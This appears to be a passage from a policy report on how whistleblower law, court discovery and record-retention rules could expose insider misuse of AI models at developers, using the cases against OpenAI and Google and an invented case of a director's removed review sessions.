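The first ground rarely covers insider misuse, because the definition of catastrophic risk excludes human-directed cyberattacks. The second ground is more useful, but it depends on what the company promised in its framework.

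Employees who aren't covered can rely on section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, an older law that applies to all industries. It protects employees who report a suspected violation of law to a government agency, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate, even when finding violations is part of their job, as it is for a security analyst.

Large developers must also give covered employees a "reasonable internal process" for reporting anonymously. The company must update the employee every month on its investigation and the actions it has taken in response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the report accuses.

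That exception doesn't stop the accused person's subordinates from reading the report and passing it on. LawAI adds that the law doesn't specify who should run the channel, so a company could let its own lawyers run it, or even an executive whom staff might want to report. Staff can use the channel if they believe in good faith what they report, but they are protected from retaliation only if they have reasonable cause to believe it.

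An employee who sues over a dismissal must show that the protected report probably contributed to it. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the employee anyway for legitimate reasons. A judge can order temporary relief while the case continues, and must consider whether the dismissal would deter colleagues from speaking up. An appeal doesn't suspend that order. The court can also make the company pay a successful employee's legal fees. LawAI considers the state's own fine, at most $10,000 per violation, far too small to deter a large developer.

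New York's general whistleblower law is broader. It covers individual contractors and former employees, and it protects reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety even if nobody has broken a law. Illinois's general law also covers such dangers, and since 2025 it has explicitly protected reports to board members.

### Listed companies and the European Union

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of listed companies who report suspected shareholder fraud or breaches of SEC rules. They can report to a federal agency, a member of Congress, or a supervisor or colleague with power to investigate. An employee who suffers retaliation has 180 days to complain to the Labor Department. The act also requires audit committees to accept anonymous employee complaints, but only about accounting and auditing.

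The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 added rewards for whistleblowers, who receive 10% to 30% of the penalties the SEC collects in cases where these exceed $1 million. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court held that Dodd-Frank's protection from retaliation covers only people who have reported to the SEC. A separate SEC rule bans anyone, including private companies such as OpenAI, from obstructing such reports, including through confidentiality agreements.

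The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive protects people who learn through work about breaches of certain EU laws and report them. Since August 2026 those laws have included the AI Act. The directive covers contractors as well as employees, and relatives who could face retaliation at work. In November 2025 the EU's AI Office opened an online tool that accepts anonymous reports and lets the office reply to the people who send them. But the directive protects reporters only if they reasonably believe that the company has broken the act, and whether it has is debatable when the AI is used only inside the company.

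One sign of a healthy risk culture under the EU's Code of Practice is that a company tells staff about its whistleblower policy every year and doesn't retaliate against people who inform the authorities. Signatories to the Code's safety chapter include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, according to METR (2026).

### The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act

U.S. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* on 15 May 2025, and the Senate referred it to committee. By June 2026, Legisletter's tracking page for the bill, *S. 1792*, listed no further action.

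Also in June, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defense bill. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, called the amendment the proposal's best chance of reaching a vote. A draft of a larger bill, the Great American AI Act, also has whistleblower provisions. In August all three were still proposals.

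The Grassley bill would protect reports of a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, whether or not the company had broken a law. It would also stop companies from forcing disputes over these reports into private arbitration. *Grassley Introduces AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Chuck Grassley's office, says the bill responds to severance and nondisclosure agreements that discourage disclosures to the federal government, including Congress. The defense amendment would cover contractors as well.

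An existing law protects employees of federal contractors who tell Congress about a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. It might help staff at a developer that sells to the government, although a court could require some connection with the contract. A bill to expand contractors' protections was on the House floor list on 30 November 2026, according to Newsroom America.

### A director's sessions disappear from review

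Suppose a security analyst in California finds that somebody has removed 40 sessions from the queue of sessions awaiting review. All 40 used a helpful-only model, and all belong to the head of research, who also sits on the company's board. The analyst can't see the prompts. The company is listed on a stock exchange, and its safety framework promises that analysts will review every helpful-only session. (The case is invented.)

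The table shows whether each law would protect a report if the analyst reasonably suspects a breach of the law in question. The last column covers the case where the analyst works in the company's Dublin office.

| Who receives the report | California law | Sarbanes-Oxley | EU directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| The board | Probably | Probably | Yes, through the company's internal channel |
| California's attorney general | Yes | No, because it covers only federal agencies | No, but it protects reports to EU and national authorities |
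| A member of Congress | Doubtful | Yes | No |
| An outside evaluator | No | No | No |
| The press | No | No | Sometimes |

California protects a report to someone with authority over the analyst. The board as a whole has that authority, but a single outside director may not. A safer choice is the anonymous channel or the chief audit executive, who can investigate and can go directly to the board. The analyst should name the head of research in the report, because the rule against sharing it with the accused covers only people the report accuses.

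California's attorney general is probably the analyst's best option outside the company. The analyst needs reasonable cause to believe that the company broke its promise to review every session, but doesn't have to know what the head of research asked the model. Without that promise, the analyst would have to argue that 40 unread sessions posed a catastrophic danger. A company that promises less in its framework therefore leaves its staff with fewer legally protected reports to make.

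The attorney general's staff would then need to understand the report. Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* reports that the office has announced plans to hire an AI expert.

**Congress.** SB 53 protects reports to a "federal authority" without defining the term, and LawAI warns that the term may not include members of Congress. Section 1102.5 protects people who give information to a public body conducting an inquiry, so the analyst would be safer if a committee were already investigating. Sarbanes-Oxley would help if the company had told investors that it reviewed all such sessions.

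The outside evaluators METR and Apollo Research are private organizations, so none of these laws protects a report to them, even if the company has invited them in. LawAI notes that SB 53 doesn't protect evaluation providers from retaliation either.

LawAI finds that SB 53 does not explicitly protect whistleblowers who go public, even when the danger is imminent. In Dublin, the analyst could go to a newspaper if the authorities had failed to take appropriate action, usually within three months, or if the analyst reasonably believed that the public was in imminent danger.

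### OpenAI's exit agreements and published policies

In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, refused to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. Sayidali and colleagues report that he risked losing nearly $2 million in shares he had already earned. After press coverage that May, OpenAI said it would not cancel former employees' vested shares, and released most of those employees from the non-disparagement terms.

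The following month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Kokotajlo, published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that confidentiality agreements silenced them, and that ordinary whistleblower laws protect reports of illegal acts, whereas many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. In July, whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate whether OpenAI's agreements had discouraged staff from contacting regulators.

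SB 53 now bans contracts that prevent the disclosures it protects. A company could probably still pay a departing employee not to criticize it in public, as long as the agreement left them free to make those disclosures.

OpenAI's policy on raising concerns, published in October 2024, bans retaliation and offers an anonymous hotline. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute found that no other leading developer had published its full whistleblowing policy. SB 53 requires frontier developers to notify covered employees of their rights but not to publish a policy, so outsiders may still be unable to check who runs a company's channel.

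### The dismissals of Korbak, Wang and Balesni

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI defended firing three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out, and gave no further detail.

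*OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (Free Press Journal, 2026) reports that the company suspected the researchers of leaking model designs. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, writes that OpenAI reportedly checked their personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at the AI safety group Redwood Research. Police had recently arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging an executive meeting room, so the company had some reason to worry about leaks.

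The researchers say they never shared OpenAI's confidential information with anyone outside the company. Korbak says he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He says talking to METR was his job. Balesni was working with other companies to keep AI systems possible to monitor. The three wrote that he took care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them. He believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term corporate interests.

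The messages and the exact rules would largely settle this, but neither side's public account includes them. Even if the researchers are right, SB 53 may not help them much. It could protect warnings they gave to managers, but it does not list METR or Greenblatt as recipients.

On 29 October, twenty House Democrats asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. They also asked whether the company had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns.

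### How often tips work, and what happens to the people who give them

Tips exposed 43% of the workplace frauds that the ACFE collected. Employees play a smaller part in big corporate scandals. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies and found that employees exposed 17% of them, still more than auditors or the SEC did. Employees exposed 41% in health care, where whistleblowers can often claim a share of the money the government recovers.

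No comparable figures exist for misuse of AI models. Tips about it may be less common than tips about fraud, because many people handle a false invoice but an executive can use a model alone.

Retaliation seems to be common, though nobody has measured it well. In 82% of the cases where Dyck and colleagues could name the employee, the employee said they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had seen their job change significantly. These were public cases at large companies, where retaliation may be worse than usual. Among American employees who reported misconduct, the share who said they had suffered retaliation rose from 21% in 2013 to 44% in 2017 and 79% in 2020, according to surveys by the Ethics & Compliance Initiative, a research group. Workplaces are unlikely to have changed that much in seven years, so changes in the survey method probably account for some of the rise.

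Individual cases are also hard to judge. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues argue that almost nobody can prove that such a dismissal was retaliation. SB 53's burden of proof is meant to address this problem.

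### Reporting misuse without leaking secrets

Developers have a real security objection to whistleblowing. An employee who copies thousands of usage records to a private drive creates a new danger, whatever their motives. A spy could also pose as a whistleblower.

The laws reduce this danger by limiting who can receive a report. SB 53 exempts covered employees' reports from California's public records law, and officials must strongly consider trade secrets and security before passing a report on. Federal trade secret law gives immunity to someone who discloses a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report a suspected violation, but this immunity does not cover disclosures to evaluators or journalists.

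A good report also needs very little secret material. The analyst could give the attorney general the 40 session numbers, their dates and the name of the account that removed them, and leave the prompts where they are. Officials could then demand the originals, but the analyst should report before routine deletion removes them.

The objection is much weaker against reports to the board or the state than against reports to the press. But an employee who is frightened enough may go to a journalist if the company ignores internal reports and the state is slow to act. A company worried about leaks therefore has a selfish reason to make its internal channel work.

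### When the log identifies the reporter

Records that expose an executive can also identify the whistleblower. Suppose 12 people can open the review queue, but the log shows that only three opened the entries for the 40 missing sessions that week. An anonymous report that lists the session numbers then has three possible authors. If the analyst who wrote it also asked the company's own AI model what SB 53 protects, the company would have a record of that question.

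LawAI expects that companies can often work out who sent an internal report, especially if only covered employees can use the channel. It also notes that SB 53 doesn't explicitly bar companies from trying.

A developer could itself ban attempts to identify whistleblowers, as the federal order on classified networks does. An outside firm could run the channel on its own website, so that a report never touches a company account, and let the whistleblower use a case number to read the monthly updates. Nobody should be able to search the logs to identify a whistleblower without written approval from an independent director whom the report doesn't accuse.

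The company should log those searches too. If a manager looked up who had opened the 40 entries and the company fired the analyst a week later, the record of that search would be strong evidence of retaliation.

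## Court orders to preserve and hand over internal records

Suppose the company fired the analyst who reported the 40 missing sessions, and the analyst sued. The analyst's lawyers could ask a judge to order the company to hand over the review queue, the session logs and any emails about them. A chief executive can overrule a security team but not a judge. But a court can act only once somebody has a legal claim, and by then the records may be gone.

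### From the first threat of a lawsuit to sanctions

Under US federal law, a company must start preserving relevant records when it reasonably expects a lawsuit, which may be months before anyone files one. It then needs to suspend routine deletion of those records, which is called a litigation hold. If software deletes usage records after 30 days, each day's delay in imposing the hold loses another day of entries.

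Once the case is under way, each side can request the other's records, a process called discovery. The records must be relevant to a claim or defence. The request must also be proportional, so the judge weighs the burden of producing the records against what is at stake and how much they would help resolve the case. A company can withhold privileged material, mainly confidential communications with its lawyers about legal advice. Trade secrets aren't exempt, but a judge can issue a protective order restricting who may read them, sometimes to only the other side's outside lawyers and experts.

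Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure applies to lost electronic records only if the company had a duty to keep them, didn't take reasonable steps to do so, and nobody can restore or replace them.

| What the judge finds | What the judge can do |
|---|---|
| The loss harmed the other side's case | Order measures no greater than necessary to cure the harm, such as letting the other side tell the jury about the loss |
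| The company meant to deprive the other side of the records | Presume that the records were unfavourable, tell the jury that it may or must presume so, or decide the case against the company |

Suppose the invented engineer broke into a competitor's network over four months, from March to June, and the competitor first threatened to sue on 10 September. With 30-day deletion, the oldest surviving log entry would date from 11 August, so the log would contain nothing about the break-ins. The company would argue that it had only followed its normal deletion schedule. The competitor's best reply would be that analysts had confirmed the misuse by, say, 15 May, and that the company should have expected a lawsuit then, when it still had entries from mid-April onwards.

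Google kept deleting employee chats after Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, sued it over its app store in August 2020. Its internal chat tool deleted one-to-one messages after 24 hours unless someone turned the history on, and Google left that default in place and let employees decide which chats to save. In March 2023 Judge James Donato found that Google had intended to keep chat evidence out of the lawsuit. At the trial that December, he told jurors they could infer that the deleted chats would have hurt Google's case. They found for Epic, but they had plenty of other evidence, so it is hard to tell how much the missing chats mattered.

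Judges have a lot of discretion over sanctions. Judge Amit Mehta, who heard the government's case about Google's search business, criticized the same practice in 2024 but imposed no sanctions, because they would not have changed his view of Google's liability.

### Demands that need no lawsuit

Government agencies and state attorneys general can demand records before they sue. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the Supreme Court held that an agency may investigate just to check that a company is obeying the law. The Federal Trade Commission, for example, can issue a civil investigative demand for documents and testimony, as it did to OpenAI in 2023.

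An official who suspected that a developer had broken its safety framework could therefore ask for its usage records without first proving the breach. But if the company refuses, the official usually has to ask a court to enforce the demand, which takes time. A company can also comply badly, as California's attorney general alleges OpenAI did in answering subpoenas about the Hugging Face attack.

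Federal criminal law deters individual executives more strongly than Rule 37(e), whose sanctions fall mainly on the company. Anyone who knowingly destroys records to obstruct a federal investigation can go to prison for up to 20 years, even if the investigation hasn't started.

### The fight over ChatGPT's logs

The best-known dispute over an AI developer's logs concerns customers' conversations, not staff use. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for using its articles to build their AI products, and other publishers later joined. The plaintiffs wanted ChatGPT's logs to see how often it reproduced their work.

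In January 2025 the publishers asked Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, who manages the case's pre-trial disputes, to make OpenAI keep all its output logs. She refused, but asked whether OpenAI could separate or anonymize the chats that users wanted deleted. By May OpenAI still hadn't said whether it would do so without an order. On 13 May, *Order* (Wang, 2025) directed OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", even if a user or a privacy law required deletion.

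OpenAI (2025) objected that the order threatened the privacy of hundreds of millions of users. Wang clarified at a hearing on 27 May that the order did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large organizations. Bloomberg's *Judge Seeks to Allay OpenAI Privacy Concerns in Copyright Case* (2025) reports that she also said the order was "not forever". District Judge Sidney Stein, who hears objections to her rulings, left it in place on 26 June. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that he thought the court could infer that some users would delete chats because they had used ChatGPT to infringe copyright.

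The two sides later agreed to end most of OpenAI's preservation duty from 26 September 2025. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) required OpenAI to keep the data it had already set aside, except data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. OpenAI also had to keep saving logs from accounts linked to website domains that the publishers had chosen. The agreement left both sides' ordinary duties under Rule 37(e) unchanged.

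By then the publishers and OpenAI were also fighting over how many conversations OpenAI had to hand over. The publishers had asked for a sample of 120 million and accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million as a first step. OpenAI then proposed to search the sample and produce only the conversations that involved the publishers' work. Wang ordered it to produce all 20 million, after removing details that could identify users.

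In its objection, OpenAI (2025) called this one of the largest transfers of private personal information a federal court had ever ordered. It said even the publishers thought only 0.001% to 0.006% of the conversations, or about 200 to 1,200, might support their claim. Stein upheld Wang's orders on 5 January 2026 and rejected the privacy argument, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. The sample was a small fraction of the tens of billions of conversations OpenAI keeps (Data Privacy and Security Insider, 2026). Stein also relied on the removal of identifying details and on the protective order.

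OpenAI had delivered the sample in December with about 19 billion redactions, which Wang said made it unusable. It produced a version with fewer redactions on 22 January, almost 25 months after the Times sued.

In March, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, from before it introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT reproducing protected text. She put off deciding on sanctions, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). Chat GPT Is Eating the World (2026), a blog that follows AI copyright cases, quotes her finding that OpenAI had not properly prepared the employee who testified on its behalf.

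That employee testified again in April, and in July the News Plaintiffs (2026) asked for sanctions. They allege that OpenAI told the court it couldn't readily search its logs or training data when it had already done so. They also say that OpenAI deleted billions of conversations after the Times sued, and compressed tens of billions more so that nobody could search them. Some deletions allegedly continued after the May 2025 order, so OpenAI had to replace more than a million conversations in the sample. The publishers want the court to stop OpenAI from relying on the sample and to tell jurors that the full logs would have shown systematic copying.

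These are allegations, though Wang said at a hearing in February that there was an "ongoing issue" about whether OpenAI had complied with her order. OpenAI replied in August that the publishers were trying to "rewrite history" and avoid proving their case, according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026). OpenAI also said it had spent hundreds of hours and millions of dollars on discovery. No public report of a ruling on sanctions had appeared by early December 2026. Briefing on whether the copyright claims need a trial began in September, and the parties had asked for it to run until 6 November.

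### What the rulings mean for staff logs

None of these orders covers OpenAI's records of how its own staff use its models. But they suggest that a developer couldn't refuse to produce such records merely because it normally deletes them or because there are millions of them. Employees would have a weaker privacy argument than customers, particularly if the company had told them it was recording their use.

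Relevance would be harder to establish for staff logs than for ChatGPT's logs, which mattered because the publishers claimed that ChatGPT copied their work. Staff logs would clearly matter if a competitor accused an engineer of using a model to break into its network, but probably not in an ordinary contract dispute. Wang applied similar reasoning in November 2024, when she refused to make the Times produce records of its use of other companies' AI tools because the case was about what OpenAI had done.

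The Times's staff have also used OpenAI's models. In *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, OpenAI accuses the newspaper of secretly deleting evidence of this use and says nobody disputed the point in court.

The privacy safeguards would need to change too. Customers' chats could still serve as evidence of copying after names were removed, but in a case about insider misuse the main question may be who typed the prompt. A judge could keep the names and let only outside lawyers and experts see them. The rulings don't settle how much protection a court would give to prompts containing research secrets.

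A court can't recover prompts that a company never stored, but it might be able to make the company start storing them. In *Columbia Pictures v. Bunnell* (2007), a federal court in California ordered a file-sharing website to preserve data about its users' requests, although the site had switched logging off. The court decided that it could require this because the data passed briefly through the server's memory. Prompts to an AI model also pass through memory, so a judge might apply the same reasoning to them, but the order would cover only future sessions.

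### What lawsuits have revealed about executives

Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's change from a nonprofit reached trial in spring 2026. Jurors saw emails, diary entries and embarrassing text messages (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes the sworn testimony of Mira Murati, the company's former technology chief. Murati said that Sam Altman had told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip review by an internal safety board, and that he had not been telling the truth.

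No usage record would have captured that conversation, so testimony can reveal things about executives that even a perfect log would not contain. The court never had to decide whether Murati was right, because the jury found that Musk had sued too late and the judge dismissed his claims, according to DW.

Evidence from one case can also help people in another. Musk's lawsuit revealed OpenAI president Greg Brockman's journal, and in March Wang ordered OpenAI to give parts of it to the newspapers and authors in the copyright case.

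Internal messages also mattered in a copyright case against Meta, where they showed staff discussing their unease about downloading pirated books from a website called Library Genesis. According to one memo, Meta's AI team had approval to use the site after "escalation to MZ", which the authors' lawyers took to mean Mark Zuckerberg. An investigator would want this kind of record if an executive had approved misuse of a model.

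OpenAI has so far kept its lawyers' discussions about a similar matter private. It trained GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 partly on two sets of books from Library Genesis, then deleted both in 2022. Its lawyers first said the company deleted the books because it no longer used them, but OpenAI later claimed privilege and refused to discuss its reasons. In November 2025, Wang ruled that OpenAI had lost its right to keep the lawyers' discussions of the deletion secret. Stein (2026) reversed her ruling in *Opinion & Order* because OpenAI's statement that nobody used the data had not revealed any legal advice.

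OpenAI recovered versions of the deleted books, and it had to disclose who was involved in the decision to delete them. A developer that consulted lawyers before deleting staff logs could probably keep their advice secret in the same way, but it would still have to reveal when it deleted the logs and who could have stopped the deletion.

### Sealed evidence and missing plaintiffs

A court can force an unwilling company to hand over evidence, but the public may never see it. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the April testimony at the centre of the sanctions dispute was largely redacted in public filings. When the next round of briefs was due in September, Stein approved a procedure for redacting confidential information from those too (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, *Judge Stein issues stipulated sealing order as briefing for summary judgment commences*, 2026).

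Some of this secrecy is justified, but judges don't grant every request for it. In the Meta case, Judge Vince Chhabria refused to seal material because he thought the company mainly wanted to avoid bad publicity.

A trial usually makes more evidence public, but many cases settle first. Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated books (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*). It settled before a trial could make the evidence public. A developer that had found serious misuse by an executive would have a similar reason to pay to keep the evidence private.

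Lawsuits are also expensive. O'Brien and Noveck report that the Times has spent more than $28 million on its cases against AI companies. Few employees who have lost their jobs could afford close to that, although some lawyers work for a share of any damages.

Some misuse has no obvious plaintiff. If a chief executive secretly used an unreleased model to plan a political campaign, there might be no one who knew about it or could show the kind of injury a court requires. Shareholders' inspection rights wouldn't help much, because they rarely cover usage records. An attorney general could investigate, but would first need some reason to look.

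### Does fear of discovery make companies keep fewer records?

Google is the best evidence that a company can avoid creating records that a court could later order it to hand over. In 2008, when it faced antitrust scrutiny, Google told employees to be careful what they wrote and set its chat tool not to save conversations by default. Judge Amit Mehta wrote in 2024 that he was "taken aback" by how far Google went to avoid leaving a paper trail.

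There is no comparable public evidence that an AI developer has cut back its staff logs for this reason, but the law gives developers an incentive to do so. A company that never recorded its staff's prompts has no logs to lose or produce, so it avoids both sanctions under Rule 37(e) and the cost of production. The ChatGPT dispute gives cautious lawyers another reason to recommend short retention periods. Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* (2025) says that Wang's rulings highlight "the risk of expansive preservation demands".

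Developers also need logs to catch thieves and investigate agents that go wrong, and a log can clear an employee or the company itself. Fear of lawsuits is therefore more likely to make a developer delete the text of prompts sooner than to make it stop logging altogether. Early deletion would still do a lot of damage, because executives' frauds typically last almost two years before anyone detects them.

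A law that required developers to keep usage records for a fixed period would change this calculation. Stockbrokers already have to keep business communications for at least three years. In December 2021 J.P. Morgan Securities agreed to pay the SEC $125 million because staff, including senior supervisors, had discussed business on personal phones and the firm hadn't saved the messages. The SEC didn't have to show that the messages concealed fraud, or that the firm had expected a lawsuit.

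A similar rule for AI developers could cover unreleased and helpful-only models, where misuse would be most dangerous. It would have to require developers to create records as well as keep them, because otherwise a company could comply by logging nothing. The rule would also give people with unrelated claims more records to request. Lawmakers could reduce that risk by limiting the use of these logs in private lawsuits unrelated to model misuse.
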